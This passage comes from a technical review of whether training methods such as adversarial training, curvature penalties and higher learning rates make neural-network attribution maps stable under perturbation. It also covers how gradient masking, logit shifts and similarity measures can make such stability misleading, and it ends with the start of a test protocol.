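How much stability can improve also depends on the network. In the full experiment, leave-one-out's top word changed in 47.5 percent of cases for BERT but in only 8.3 percent for Llama 70B, a much larger language model. Stability training could lower Llama's figure by at most 8.3 points, so a test on Llama could easily miss an effect that would be obvious on BERT.

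In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) provide a baseline for SHAP. They attacked a small neural network that detects phishing links and measured how much its sampled SHAP values changed. The values changed more under larger perturbations, and they changed most for the features with the largest input gradients. This suggests that penalising gradients could make SHAP values more stable. However, a perfectly linear network would show the same pattern, since shifting a feature changes its SHAP value in proportion to its weight. The attacks also aimed to change the prediction, and when the prediction changes, a different explanation may be correct.

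Their summary measure for tree-based models, the Explainability Stability Index, would be a poor choice for testing transfer. It divides the average movement at each perturbation size by the movement at the largest size:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

If the movement $\bar D$ grows in proportion to the perturbation, the index is 0.5 however large the movement is. A network whose SHAP values moved a tenth as far as before would still score 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev themselves say the index describes the shape of the curve for one model, not the absolute amount of movement.

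## Does smoothing the whole function, without choosing an explainer, stabilise more of them?

Some training methods make a network smoother without computing an attribution map. They limit the function's curvature, the size of the weights or the sharpness of the activation functions. They are a useful control for stability training because they don't target any one explainer's map, which training could otherwise stabilise while leaving the rest unstable. If maps are unstable because of the function's shape, these methods should stabilise several explainers together.

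In convolutional networks, smoothing the whole function does mostly stabilise more explanation methods, though none of the experiments below includes LIME or sampling-based SHAP. In transformers, attention maps often don't improve when the other explanations do.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training gives one of the clearest joint gains. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet photographs, one trained normally and one trained on images with adversarial changes of up to 8 grey levels. The table shows the top-k attack results. The cosine distances are again integrated over perturbation limits from 2 to 16 grey levels, and the last two columns give the average share of the top 1,000 pixels that stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack.

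| Explainer | Cosine distance, normal | Cosine distance, adversarial | Top pixels kept, normal | Top pixels kept, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.93 | 0.31 | 24% | 74% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.18 | 35% | 85% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.22 | 46% | 77% |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.41 | 0.21 | 51% | 74% |

The distance fell by half to three quarters for all four explainers. The gain was much larger than in the same group's CIFAR-10 experiment, where the training perturbations were tiny.

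In the normal network, Uniform Gradient, which averages over noisy copies of the input, kept twice as many top pixels as the saliency map. In the adversarially trained network, the two methods kept the same share. We would expect this if the function had become smoother, because averaging a smooth function over nearby inputs changes it little. Part of SmoothGrad's gain may still come from lower sampling noise, as its 50 noisy copies probably agree better in a smoother network.

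One measure, the shift in the map's centre of mass, did not improve for every explainer. It fell from 22.45 to 5.70 for the saliency map, but only from 5.81 to 5.75 for Uniform Gradient. Under the attack that steers the explanation towards a prescribed map, Uniform Gradient's shift rose slightly, from 5.48 to 5.69.

These results don't show that lower curvature caused the gain, because adversarial training changes several things at once. It trains the network to ignore faint pixel patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The network then has to rely on other features, and that alone might make its maps steadier. Adversarial training also makes the function less steep. Wang and colleagues didn't measure slope or curvature on these two networks, and they don't report either network's accuracy.

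### Separating curvature from slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured what adversarial training and five other methods do to a network's geometry. They argue that the size of the Hessian is a misleading measure of curvature, since halving a function halves its Hessian without making it any more linear. They therefore divide by the length of the gradient:

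$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

If the normalised curvature $C$ never exceeds $c$, shifting the input by a length $e$ changes the gradient by at most $ec\,\exp(ec)$ times its length. Guarantees about cosine distance and top-k intersection need a relative bound of this kind.

Dividing by the gradient also stops a network from lowering the penalty just by becoming more confident, which it can do under SSR. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $w$ the difference between the slopes of the two logits. Inside one cell of a ReLU network, the loss gradient has length $(1-p)\|w\|$ and the loss Hessian has size $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives $p\|w\|$, which greater confidence does not lower. Networks tend to be more confident on training images than on test images, so this may explain why Srinivas and colleagues found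 gradients and Hessians more than ten times as large on test images, while a normal network's normalised curvature differed by only 2.5 percent between the two sets.

To lower this quantity, they built low-curvature networks from layers whose curvature is easy to limit. Each activation is a shifted softplus,

$$s_0(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta t}}{2},$$

which approaches ReLU for large $\beta$ and the straight line $t/2$ for small $\beta$. The network learns a separate $\beta$ for every such layer, and the loss penalises large values. Other parts of the design limit how much each layer can magnify a difference between inputs. The penalty involves no images at all, so a network cannot satisfy it by being smooth only around the training data.

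The next table gives averages over CIFAR-100 test images for ResNet-18 networks. The last column is the accuracy under an adversarial attack of length 0.1.

| Training | Slope | Hessian size | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
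| Penalty on slope | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Penalty on the Hessian (CURE) | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Low-curvature network with slope penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Adversarial training cut the slope by 59 percent and normalised curvature by 76 percent. The low-curvature network had almost the same curvature as the adversarially trained one, but it was slightly steeper than the normal network and hardly more robust to attacks on its predictions. Comparing several explainers on the low-curvature and adversarially trained networks would be a good test of what stabilises them. If they were about as stable on both, low curvature would be the likely cause. If they were stable only on the adversarially trained network, its gentler slope or the features it had learned would be more likely causes.

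Srinivas and colleagues tested only the input gradient of the loss, and only with random noise. The relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller on their low-curvature networks than on the normal one, and the slope penalty gave the best results. The noise had a length of at most 0.1, which is less than half a grey level per value when spread over the 3,072 values of a small colour image with pixels from 0 to 1. The result might therefore not hold under an attribution attack with the usual limits.

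The table also shows that slope and curvature are hard to change separately. Penalising the slope lowered normalised curvature by two thirds, although the penalty contains no second derivatives. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this happens because part of the loss Hessian is built from the slopes of the logits. Penalising the Hessian lowered the slope as much as penalising the slope did.

### Five explainers on a smoother network

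For evidence on several explainers without adversarial training, we can turn to Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They combined three ways of reducing curvature. The first is weight decay, since in a fully connected network the weights and the activation's derivatives together limit the Hessian. The second is to train with softplus instead of ReLU. The third is to penalise the Hessian of the class score directly:

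$$\ell(x) + \zeta\,\|H(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\|Hv\|^2, \quad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel. The identity on the right makes the penalty practical to compute by replacing those passes with one extra pass for each random vector $v$.

They compared a small CIFAR-10 network that used all three methods with one that used none. The table gives the average correlation between each explainer's maps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 6 grey levels.

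| Explainer | Original network | Smoother network | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 | 60% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 | 62% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 | 73% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 78% |

All five explainers improved, each closing more than half of the distance to a perfect correlation. The improvement in layer-wise relevance propagation is the most informative because, in most layers, the version used here divides relevance according to activations and positive weights, without using the input gradient. Its improvement therefore suggests that the inner layers became steadier too.

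The input gradient is not quite a held-out explainer in this experiment. When the input shifts by a tiny $\tau v$, the gradient changes by about $\tau Hv$, so the Hessian penalty nearly penalises how far the saliency map moves under Gaussian noise, which the experiment also uses to test the map. But the other four explainers improved by a similar share or more, and Dombrowski and colleagues report that each of the three methods on its own helped all five explainers.

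Random noise is a weaker test than an attack. The maps also showed only absolute values, so a pixel whose score changed from strongly positive to strongly negative would have counted as unchanged. I therefore trust the direction of these results more than their size.

Accuracy fell only slightly unless the smoothing was strong. The next table shows each method separately, for the saliency map under the same noise. There is no weight decay except where stated.

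| Training | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| ReLU, strong weight decay | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | 85.6% | 0.61 | 59 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$, strong weight decay | 86.1% | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$, mild Hessian penalty | 85.7% | 0.73 | 21 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$, medium Hessian penalty | 85.6% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
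| Softplus, $\beta=10$, very strong Hessian penalty | 80.1% | 0.94 | 0.43 |

A mild Hessian penalty more than doubled the correlation without reducing accuracy, so these networks did not become stable by learning less. Strong weight decay raised it nearly as much in a plain ReLU network, where smaller weights make the gradient's jumps smaller.

Hessian norm alone does not predict stability. Strong weight decay gave a norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64, while the medium Hessian penalty gave a similar norm, 8.5, but a correlation of 0.84. Setting $\beta=1$ gave a correlation of 0.61, close to that of weight decay, with a norm six times larger. Normalised curvature may explain this, because weight decay probably shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, and a smaller gradient needs less disturbance to change direction.

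A plot of all five explainers against normalised curvature across these networks would be even more useful. The comparison of five explainers above can't provide one, because its original network uses ReLU and so has no meaningful Hessian norm. But it does suggest that a joint gain doesn't require adversarial robustness. Two of its three ingredients, softplus and weight decay, together lowered curvature in the CIFAR-100 experiment without making the predictions noticeably more robust.

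### Networks with a slope of at most 1

A designer can limit slope instead of curvature. Dividing a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value keeps the layer from magnifying the distance between two inputs. If every layer in a plain stack has this property, the whole network has a slope of at most 1 everywhere, not only near the data.

This guarantee covers a different group of explainers from those a curvature penalty covers. It holds at every masked input, so no SHAP score with a fixed baseline can move by more than $2e$, and the same bound holds for patch-based LIME under the conditions given earlier. It also covers Grad-CAM in networks that average each feature map before a single linear layer. The constraint applies to each layer separately, so the activations of the last convolutional layer, taken together, cannot move further than the image does. A limit on the overall function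 would not ensure this, because channels can cancel each other out.

The saliency map gets no such guarantee, since a slope bound does not stop it from flipping.

The SHAP guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for large perturbations. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels moves the image by 1.74, so each SHAP score may move by up to 3.5. That matters more when the scores are small, so a network with small outputs could still have SHAP scores that change order easily.

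Networks like this can also be hard to train. Srinivas and colleagues used convolutions and fully connected layers with this property, but training tended to diverge or fail when they imposed the same limit on batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. They had to let those layers magnify differences, so their low-curvature networks are not guaranteed to have a slope of at most 1. The average loss gradient of these networks was steeper than a normal network's.

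### Raising the learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, train with larger steps instead of adding a penalty. If the loss is a valley with curvature $\lambda$ along one weight, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training can settle only in valleys with curvature below $2/\eta$. That limit is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 at 0.5.

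This flatness is with respect to the weights, while explainers depend on the pixels. The two are linked because the first layer multiplies weights by pixels, so a small change in the pixels has the same effect on that layer as some change in its weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues use an inequality based on this link to argue that a higher learning rate lowers the curvature with respect to the input.

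Their argument has two gaps. First, the inequality limits the slopes of the outputs, and they derive curvature from those slopes using the same approximation as SSR, which omits the jumps at cell borders. Second, reducing the upper limit on curvature doesn't necessarily reduce the curvature, which may already have been well below the old limit. They did not measure curvature in the experiments on several explainers, so the support for the idea comes from the stability of the maps.

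They measured this by searching for the perturbation that most changes a map's direction. Their sensitivity score is about $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original and perturbed maps, so it is 0 when the direction is unchanged and 1.41 when the maps are at right angles. The table covers a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 test images each.

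| Explainer | Imagenette, low rate | Imagenette, high rate | Imagenette, adversarial | CIFAR-10, low rate | CIFAR-10, high rate | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
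| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On Imagenette, the higher learning rate at least halved the sensitivity of all six explainers, including Grad-CAM, and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 percent. The higher rate needed no extra computation, whereas an explicit penalty on the slope made training about four times slower.

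On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and the input gradient became more stable, but integrated gradients became somewhat less stable and DeepLIFT's sensitivity doubled. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the image with a baseline, so perhaps the function became smoother around the images but not between them and the baseline. With 500 test images, the differences are unlikely to be due to which images were chosen, but another training run might give a different result.

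The low-rate networks are also a weak baseline, because their learning rate of 0.005 is a hundredth of the high rate and a twentieth of the initial rate that Srinivas and colleagues used for every network. Someone who already trains at an ordinary rate may gain much less from raising it.

The attack also seems to have been weak. It took 10 steps, and if each step was 0.01 long, together they covered at most a tenth of the permitted distance. In a separate test of the low-rate Imagenette network, random perturbations moved the integrated gradients maps by 0.20 on average, twice as far as the attack did. Unless those perturbations were larger than the attack's, the attack missed the worst case. It also relied on the curvature that comes from converting outputs to log-probabilities, so on ReLU networks it could not use the jumps in the gradient.

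Every stability score should be reported with the network's accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues also took the low-rate Imagenette network and replaced its ReLU activations with a very smooth softplus after training. All six sensitivities fell to 0.00, but the network's accuracy was 10 percent, no better than guessing.

### Attention maps can get worse

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, and each layer computes attention weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other. Explainers for these networks often use the weights directly, so, like Grad-CAM, they depend on the network's internal computations. A smooth function from input to output therefore doesn't guarantee stable maps.

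Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of attention maps depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. Transformers normally pass attention scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. With two patches, if the entropy can't drop below 0.67, the weights must lie between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If it can drop to 0.33, they can range from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). A higher learning rate lets the entropy fall further, so the attention weights can vary more.

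This explains how far attention could move, but not how far a small change to the image will move it. The Imagenette experiments still fit the idea. The table gives sensitivities for a ViT-B/16-type transformer, first with the usual softmax and then with an unnormalised version.

| Attention map | Softmax, low rate | Softmax, high rate | No normalisation, low rate | No normalisation, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
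| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout (layers combined in sequence) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow (attention traced through the layers) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the input gradient from 0.11 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 67 to 73 percent. But it made attention rollout almost three times as sensitive and attention flow twice as sensitive. A penalty on the slope had much the same effect, with sensitivities of 0.30 for rollout and 0.40 for flow. The higher learning rate and the penalty both lowered the average entropy from 5.26 to about 5.03 (the maximum is 5.27). With adversarial training, the entropy stayed near the maximum and most of the attention maps became slightly more stable.

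Without softmax normalisation, the higher learning rate stabilised three of the five attention maps. But four of the five were still less stable than in the ordinary softmax network at the low rate, so removing softmax is much more useful for testing the theory than for getting stable maps. The benefit also appeared only with the GELU activation function, not with the others tested, including ReLU and softplus.

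Entropy can't be the whole explanation either. In a smaller softmax transformer on CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's attention from 0.91 to 0.00 but raised that of rollout from 0.70 to 0.77. Average entropy was almost exactly at its maximum in both networks, so it can't explain why the last layer's attention became completely stable while rollout became slightly less stable.

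## How can changed geometry be told from a masked explainer?

Maps can look stable because the network's function has become smoother, or because the test was too weak to disturb them. The same ambiguity arose earlier in research on adversarial examples. Most attacks on predictions follow the gradient of the loss, and some defences leave that gradient missing, random or close to zero. These attacks then fail even though inputs that would fool the network still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on it. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

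They also listed five signs that an attack is failing for this reason. Each has a natural counterpart for attribution maps.

| Sign in attacks on predictions | Counterpart for maps |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than long searches | A single step moves the map further than a long search |
| Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them | A gradient-free search moves the map further |
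| Attacks fail even with no limit on the perturbation | With no limit, the map moves less than it would if another image of the same class replaced the original |
| Random sampling succeeds where the attack does not | Random noise moves the map further than the attack |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | A larger limit does not move the map further |

In the Imagenette test of Mehrpanah and colleagues, random perturbations moved integrated gradients (IG) maps further than the attack did, which may be a sign of a masked explainer.

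The absence of all five signs is only weak evidence against masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss some cases, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise later researchers for treating it as a sufficient test. Proving that a defence works is also harder than refuting it, because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while a critic needs only one that does.

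Attacks on explanation maps are more prone to gradient masking than attacks on predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the saliency map of a ReLU network is piecewise constant, so a naive attack has no gradient to follow even on an undefended network.

### When the search runs on a different network

Attackers usually get round this by searching on a softplus copy of the network, but the copy can hide the instability they are looking for. Take a network with one hidden layer whose units shift the input but don't rescale it. Its softplus copy is exactly the original function blurred over a width of about $1/\beta$. Suppose the network computes $x$ plus a fine zigzag whose slope alternates between 2 and −2 every 0.001. The gradient jumps between 3 and −1, so a shift of 0.001 can reverse its sign. With $\beta = 10$, the blur covers about a hundred segments of the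 zigzag, and the copy's gradient is practically 1 everywhere. The search therefore gets no signal, although a few random shifts of the original network's input would expose the instability.

Stability training could create such a gap unintentionally. ART, for example, computes its alignment penalty on a softplus version of the network with $\beta = 50$, but its classification loss on the ReLU version. An attack that uses a similar softplus copy searches the version that training stabilised.

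Athalye and colleagues faced a related problem with defences that contain a step without useful derivatives. They ran the real network forwards and used a smooth substitute only to compute derivatives. When they used the substitute in both directions, the attack failed against one defence and was many times weaker against another. Attacks on explanation maps normally use a smooth substitute in both directions. They still work well on ordinary ReLU networks, so they are not necessarily weak in general, but an evaluator should also try computing the map from the real network and using the substitute only for the map's derivatives.

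Max-pooling layers also create kinks, because they pass on the largest of several activations, and a small change to the image can alter which one that is. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that a one-step perturbation of 8 grey levels switched 7.7 percent of the ReLU units and 20.6 percent of the max-pooling units in a small CIFAR-10 network. A copy that replaces only ReLU still has the kinks from max-pooling.

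*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, the paper that introduced ATEX, avoids the mismatch by using softplus networks for training, attacks and explanations, and for its baseline. The attack therefore targets the same function that the explanations describe, but the results don't automatically carry over to a supplier who uses ReLU.

### When the map hardly depends on the image

A network that produced the same map for every image would get a perfect stability score. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that a loss that compares only clean and perturbed maps can reach its minimum this way, and that earlier work on stability training did not check for it. Their fidelity measure is meant to catch this. A second measure, deviation, compares the original network's clean maps with the defended network's perturbed ones, so it includes the effects of both the training and the attack.

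Some explainers can produce a constant map more easily than others. A constant input gradient means the class score is linear, which is a real change in geometry rather than masking. IG scores must add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, so an identical IG map for every image would mean an identical class score. Grad-CAM has no such constraint, because it also depends on inner activations.

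Fidelity is measured against the original network's maps, which is a drawback when training ought to change those maps. ART is designed to make gradients look more like the image, and adversarial training pushes a network towards different features. In both cases, a large distance from the original maps may reflect a real change in how the network classifies.

It is more direct to compare the maps of different images within one network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make this a requirement: an explainer should give similar maps for similar cases and different maps for clearly different ones. Dividing the movement under attack by the usual distance between the maps of two different images combines both conditions. With invented numbers:

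| | Normal | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement under attack | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distance between maps of different images | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

Networks A and B look equally stable in the first row, but network B's maps are nearly the same for all images, and an attack changes them almost as much as they ever differ between images.

Sometimes an explanation is stable because of the explainer rather than the network. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which most saliency methods produced very similar maps for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. If a map depends so little on what the network has learned, its stability is weak evidence about the training.

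### When the logits shift together

A classifier turns its logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show what this means for explanations. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, so that $\tilde z_i = z_i + g$. Then

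$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{z_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i,$$

$$\nabla \tilde z_i = \nabla z_i + \nabla g .$$

The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradients stay the same, but each logit's gradient can become almost anything.

Adding the same function to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the predictions, unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to question what logit gradients explain, but it can also make a logit's gradient look stable. Suppose a network has two logits, $z_1 = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ and $z_2 = -x$. The gradient of $z_1$ swings between −9 and 11. Adding $g = -0.01\sin(1000x)$ to both logits turns $z_1$ into $x$, whose gradient is 1 everywhere, and moves the oscillation into $z_2$.

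A transfer test can also miss this shift. IG, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP would all give stable maps if applied to the new $z_1$, so passing with all four would not show that the predictions had become smoother. An evaluator can remove the effect by explaining the difference between two logits, which $g$ does not change. In the example, the difference is $2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ before and after the shift, and its gradient still ranges from −8 to 12. Explaining the probabilities also works, but their gradients become very small when the network is confident, which makes raw distances between maps look small.

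RAR cannot gain from such a shift because its penalty uses the loss. SSR can't either, because adding the same gradient to all logits leaves its curvature matrix unchanged. ART is more exposed because it uses logit gradients. Its comparison with the runner-up class gives some protection, because if $\nabla g$ dominated both classes' gradients, both would be about equally close to the image and the penalty would stay near 0.69. But Singh and colleagues also define their maps on the logits, so their results for IG and GradSHAP don't rule out a smaller shift.

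It is unclear how often ordinary training produces such shifts. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce the same outputs and probability gradients but very different logit gradients. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), altering a network badly distorted its logit-based heat maps but did not change its probability-based maps. Researchers have also deliberately built networks that give misleading explanations.

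### When the similarity measure misleads

Top-$k$ intersection counts only exact pixel matches, so if every bright pixel moves one place to the right, the score can collapse although a person would hardly notice. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a top pixel as kept if it lies in a small window around one of the other map's top pixels. For IG on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the score after a top-$k$ attack was near 40 percent by the usual measure and above 90 percent with 3-by-3 windows, so the attack had mostly moved the bright pixels by a single place. The usual measure can also make random noise look like a strong attack.

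Training that merely removed this jitter could therefore raise top-$k$ intersection a great deal without making any difference to a reader.

The choice of measure can also change which network looks better. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet photographs and compared the IG maps of two ResNet-50 networks. The normally trained network did better than the adversarially trained one by top-$k$ intersection, 26 percent to 19, but slightly worse with 7-by-7 windows, 71 percent to 73.

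The more lenient measure can give unrelated maps high scores. If 1,000 top pixels lie scattered at random over a 224-by-224 image, the 7-by-7 windows around them cover about 63 percent of it, so a second random map would get that score by chance. On MNIST, 3-by-3 windows around 100 pixels cover about 70 percent of the image if the pixels are scattered, but only 18 percent if they form one compact block. The chance level therefore depends on how clustered the map is, and a difference between 71 and 73 percent is a weak basis for ranking two networks.

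These results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 85 percent of its top IG pixels under a deliberate attack. Differences in the training or in how the two groups computed the maps may explain the conflict. Kamath and colleagues' figures for the adversarially trained network are nearly identical for GradSHAP and Input×Gradient, which is odd for two different explainers, so their comparison needs repeating.

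They also tried to build a stronger attack by optimising the windowed score directly, but it lowered that score less than the ordinary top-$k$ attack did. An attack designed to lower a score should lower it at least as far as one with a different target, so the search evidently failed to find the strongest attack, and the high windowed scores are not worst-case results.

No single measure avoids all these problems. Hahnemann and colleagues compared 20 heat maps with their target square and found that common measures rank them differently. One map had a mean squared error of 0.03 and a structural similarity of 0.69. Another had a larger error (0.04) but a higher structural similarity (0.81).

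### What ART's own checks cover

Singh and colleagues tested their method for gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, the ART network classified 37.58 percent of images correctly after an attack of 40 steps, 37.42 percent after 100 steps and 37.18 percent after 500. Under a gradient-free attack on 1,000 images, it classified 44.7 percent correctly. It classified 72.72 percent correctly when the perturbations were computed on an adversarially trained network, and 88.45 percent when they were computed on a normal network.

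These are good results for the predictions, because longer searches hardly helped the attacks, and attacks with access to the ART network's gradients did better than those without it. But none of these checks involved attacking an attribution map. An attack on predictions needs first derivatives, which can be useful even in a network where the second derivatives needed to attack a map are zero. Attacks on maps can also need far more steps, as in the Grad-CAM experiment, and ART's main map attack on CIFAR-10 ran for only 50.

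ART's results show that a network can have more robust predictions but less stable explanations. Under attack, the adversarially trained network got 44.07 percent of its predictions right, compared with 37.58 percent for ART, but its IG maps were less stable. Singh and colleagues also trained a variant that directly penalised changes in the gradient map. Its top-$k$ intersection for IG was 74.78 percent, compared with 69 percent for adversarial training, but only 15.15 percent of its predictions stayed correct under attack.

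They do derive a link between the two. For an explainer whose scores add up to the class score,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|A(x) - A(x')\|_1 .$$

A stable map therefore limits the change in the class score. The reverse doesn't hold, because changes in individual attributions can cancel. If a map goes from $(3,-2)$ to $(-2,3)$, the total is 1 both times, but the distance between the maps is 10. Robust predictions therefore don't rule out masking in the maps.

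The missing check is feasible. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam and Lapid, 2022) manipulated several explainers' maps without using gradients, and *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) changed the maps of ImageNet networks with access only to predictions and explanations.

### What transfer does and doesn't prove

If IG becomes stable but SHAP doesn't, masking is only one possible explanation. The function may really have become smoother along the line from the baseline but stayed steep at the inputs SHAP uses, where some features are masked, as in the constructed two-feature example. Similarly, unstable inner activations can keep Grad-CAM from becoming stable, and an explainer that was already stable has little room to improve.

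A successful test is also ambiguous. Saliency maps and SmoothGrad rely on many of the same gradients, so a gain on both may come from changes in a small region around the image. A shift in the logits affects every explainer applied to them. A badly chosen softplus copy can make attacks fail on several gradient-based explainers. Even without these problems, a successful test covers only the regions that the tested explainers use, for the images and perturbations in the experiment.

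Combining the transfer results with other measurements narrows down the possibilities.

| Result | Most likely reading | Check that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual attack leaves the map stable, but noise or a gradient-free search moves it | The usual attack failed | Repeated runs on the same image, to measure the explainer's own noise |
| Maps of one logit are stable, maps of logit differences are not | The logits shifted together | The same comparison on the normal network |
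| Maps are stable, but nearly identical for different images | The maps lost their content | The same comparison on the normal network |
| Top-$k$ intersection rises, but cosine distance and windowed scores don't improve | The gain comes from the measure | The gap between the top scores and the rest |
| Gradient maps are stable and curvature near the image is lower, but SHAP is unstable | The function is smoother only near the data | Slopes at the masked inputs |
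| Gradient maps and SHAP are stable, but Grad-CAM is unstable | The function is smoother, but the inner layers are not steady | Movement of the last convolutional layer's activations |
| SHAP is stable, but the saliency map is not | Small ripples remain on a smoother function | Gradient changes over larger distances |
| A normal network with equally low accuracy is just as stable | The network learned less | Several training runs |
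| All explainers are stable, and slope and curvature are lower wherever they evaluate the network | The geometry changed broadly | A new kind of attack |

### Why the explainers' errors should be independent

Schuster and Boge argue that agreement between several explainers makes an explanation more trustworthy only if the explainers are prone to different kinds of error. Several methods may agree on a wrong explanation, so each must first be shown to give similar maps for similar cases and different maps for different ones. Their paper is purely conceptual, and they leave open how well these criteria predict correct explanations.

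The reasoning about agreement on a single input also applies to transfer. Suppose changed geometry and masking seem equally likely before any test, and an explainer shows a gain 90 percent of the time if the geometry has changed and 20 percent if it hasn't. One gain then raises the probability of changed geometry to 82 percent. A second gain with independent errors raises it to 95 percent. But if both gains depend on the same faulty attack, the second leaves the probability at 82 percent.

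Schuster and Boge give saliency maps, LIME and SHAP as an example of methods with different sources of error. Saliency maps do seem to differ from the other two in this way, but LIME and SHAP are much less independent of each other, because both can rely on the same masked images. An evaluator whose test already includes SHAP would therefore learn more from adding Grad-CAM than from adding LIME.

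It also matters that the attacks are independent of each other. An attack on SHAP doesn't need a softplus copy of the network, so a poor copy cannot explain why both IG and SHAP resist direct attacks.

### A test protocol

The following test would distinguish between most of these interpretations. It takes more work than the usual comparison, but an evaluator could start with a small network and a few hundred images.

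1. Train at least four kinds of network: one normally, one with stability training, one with adversarial training, and one with the same schedule and activation function as the stability-trained network but without its penalty. Repeat each with several sets of initial weights. Hahnemann and colleagues trained three networks for each setting, which is enough to reveal large differences between runs but not small ones.

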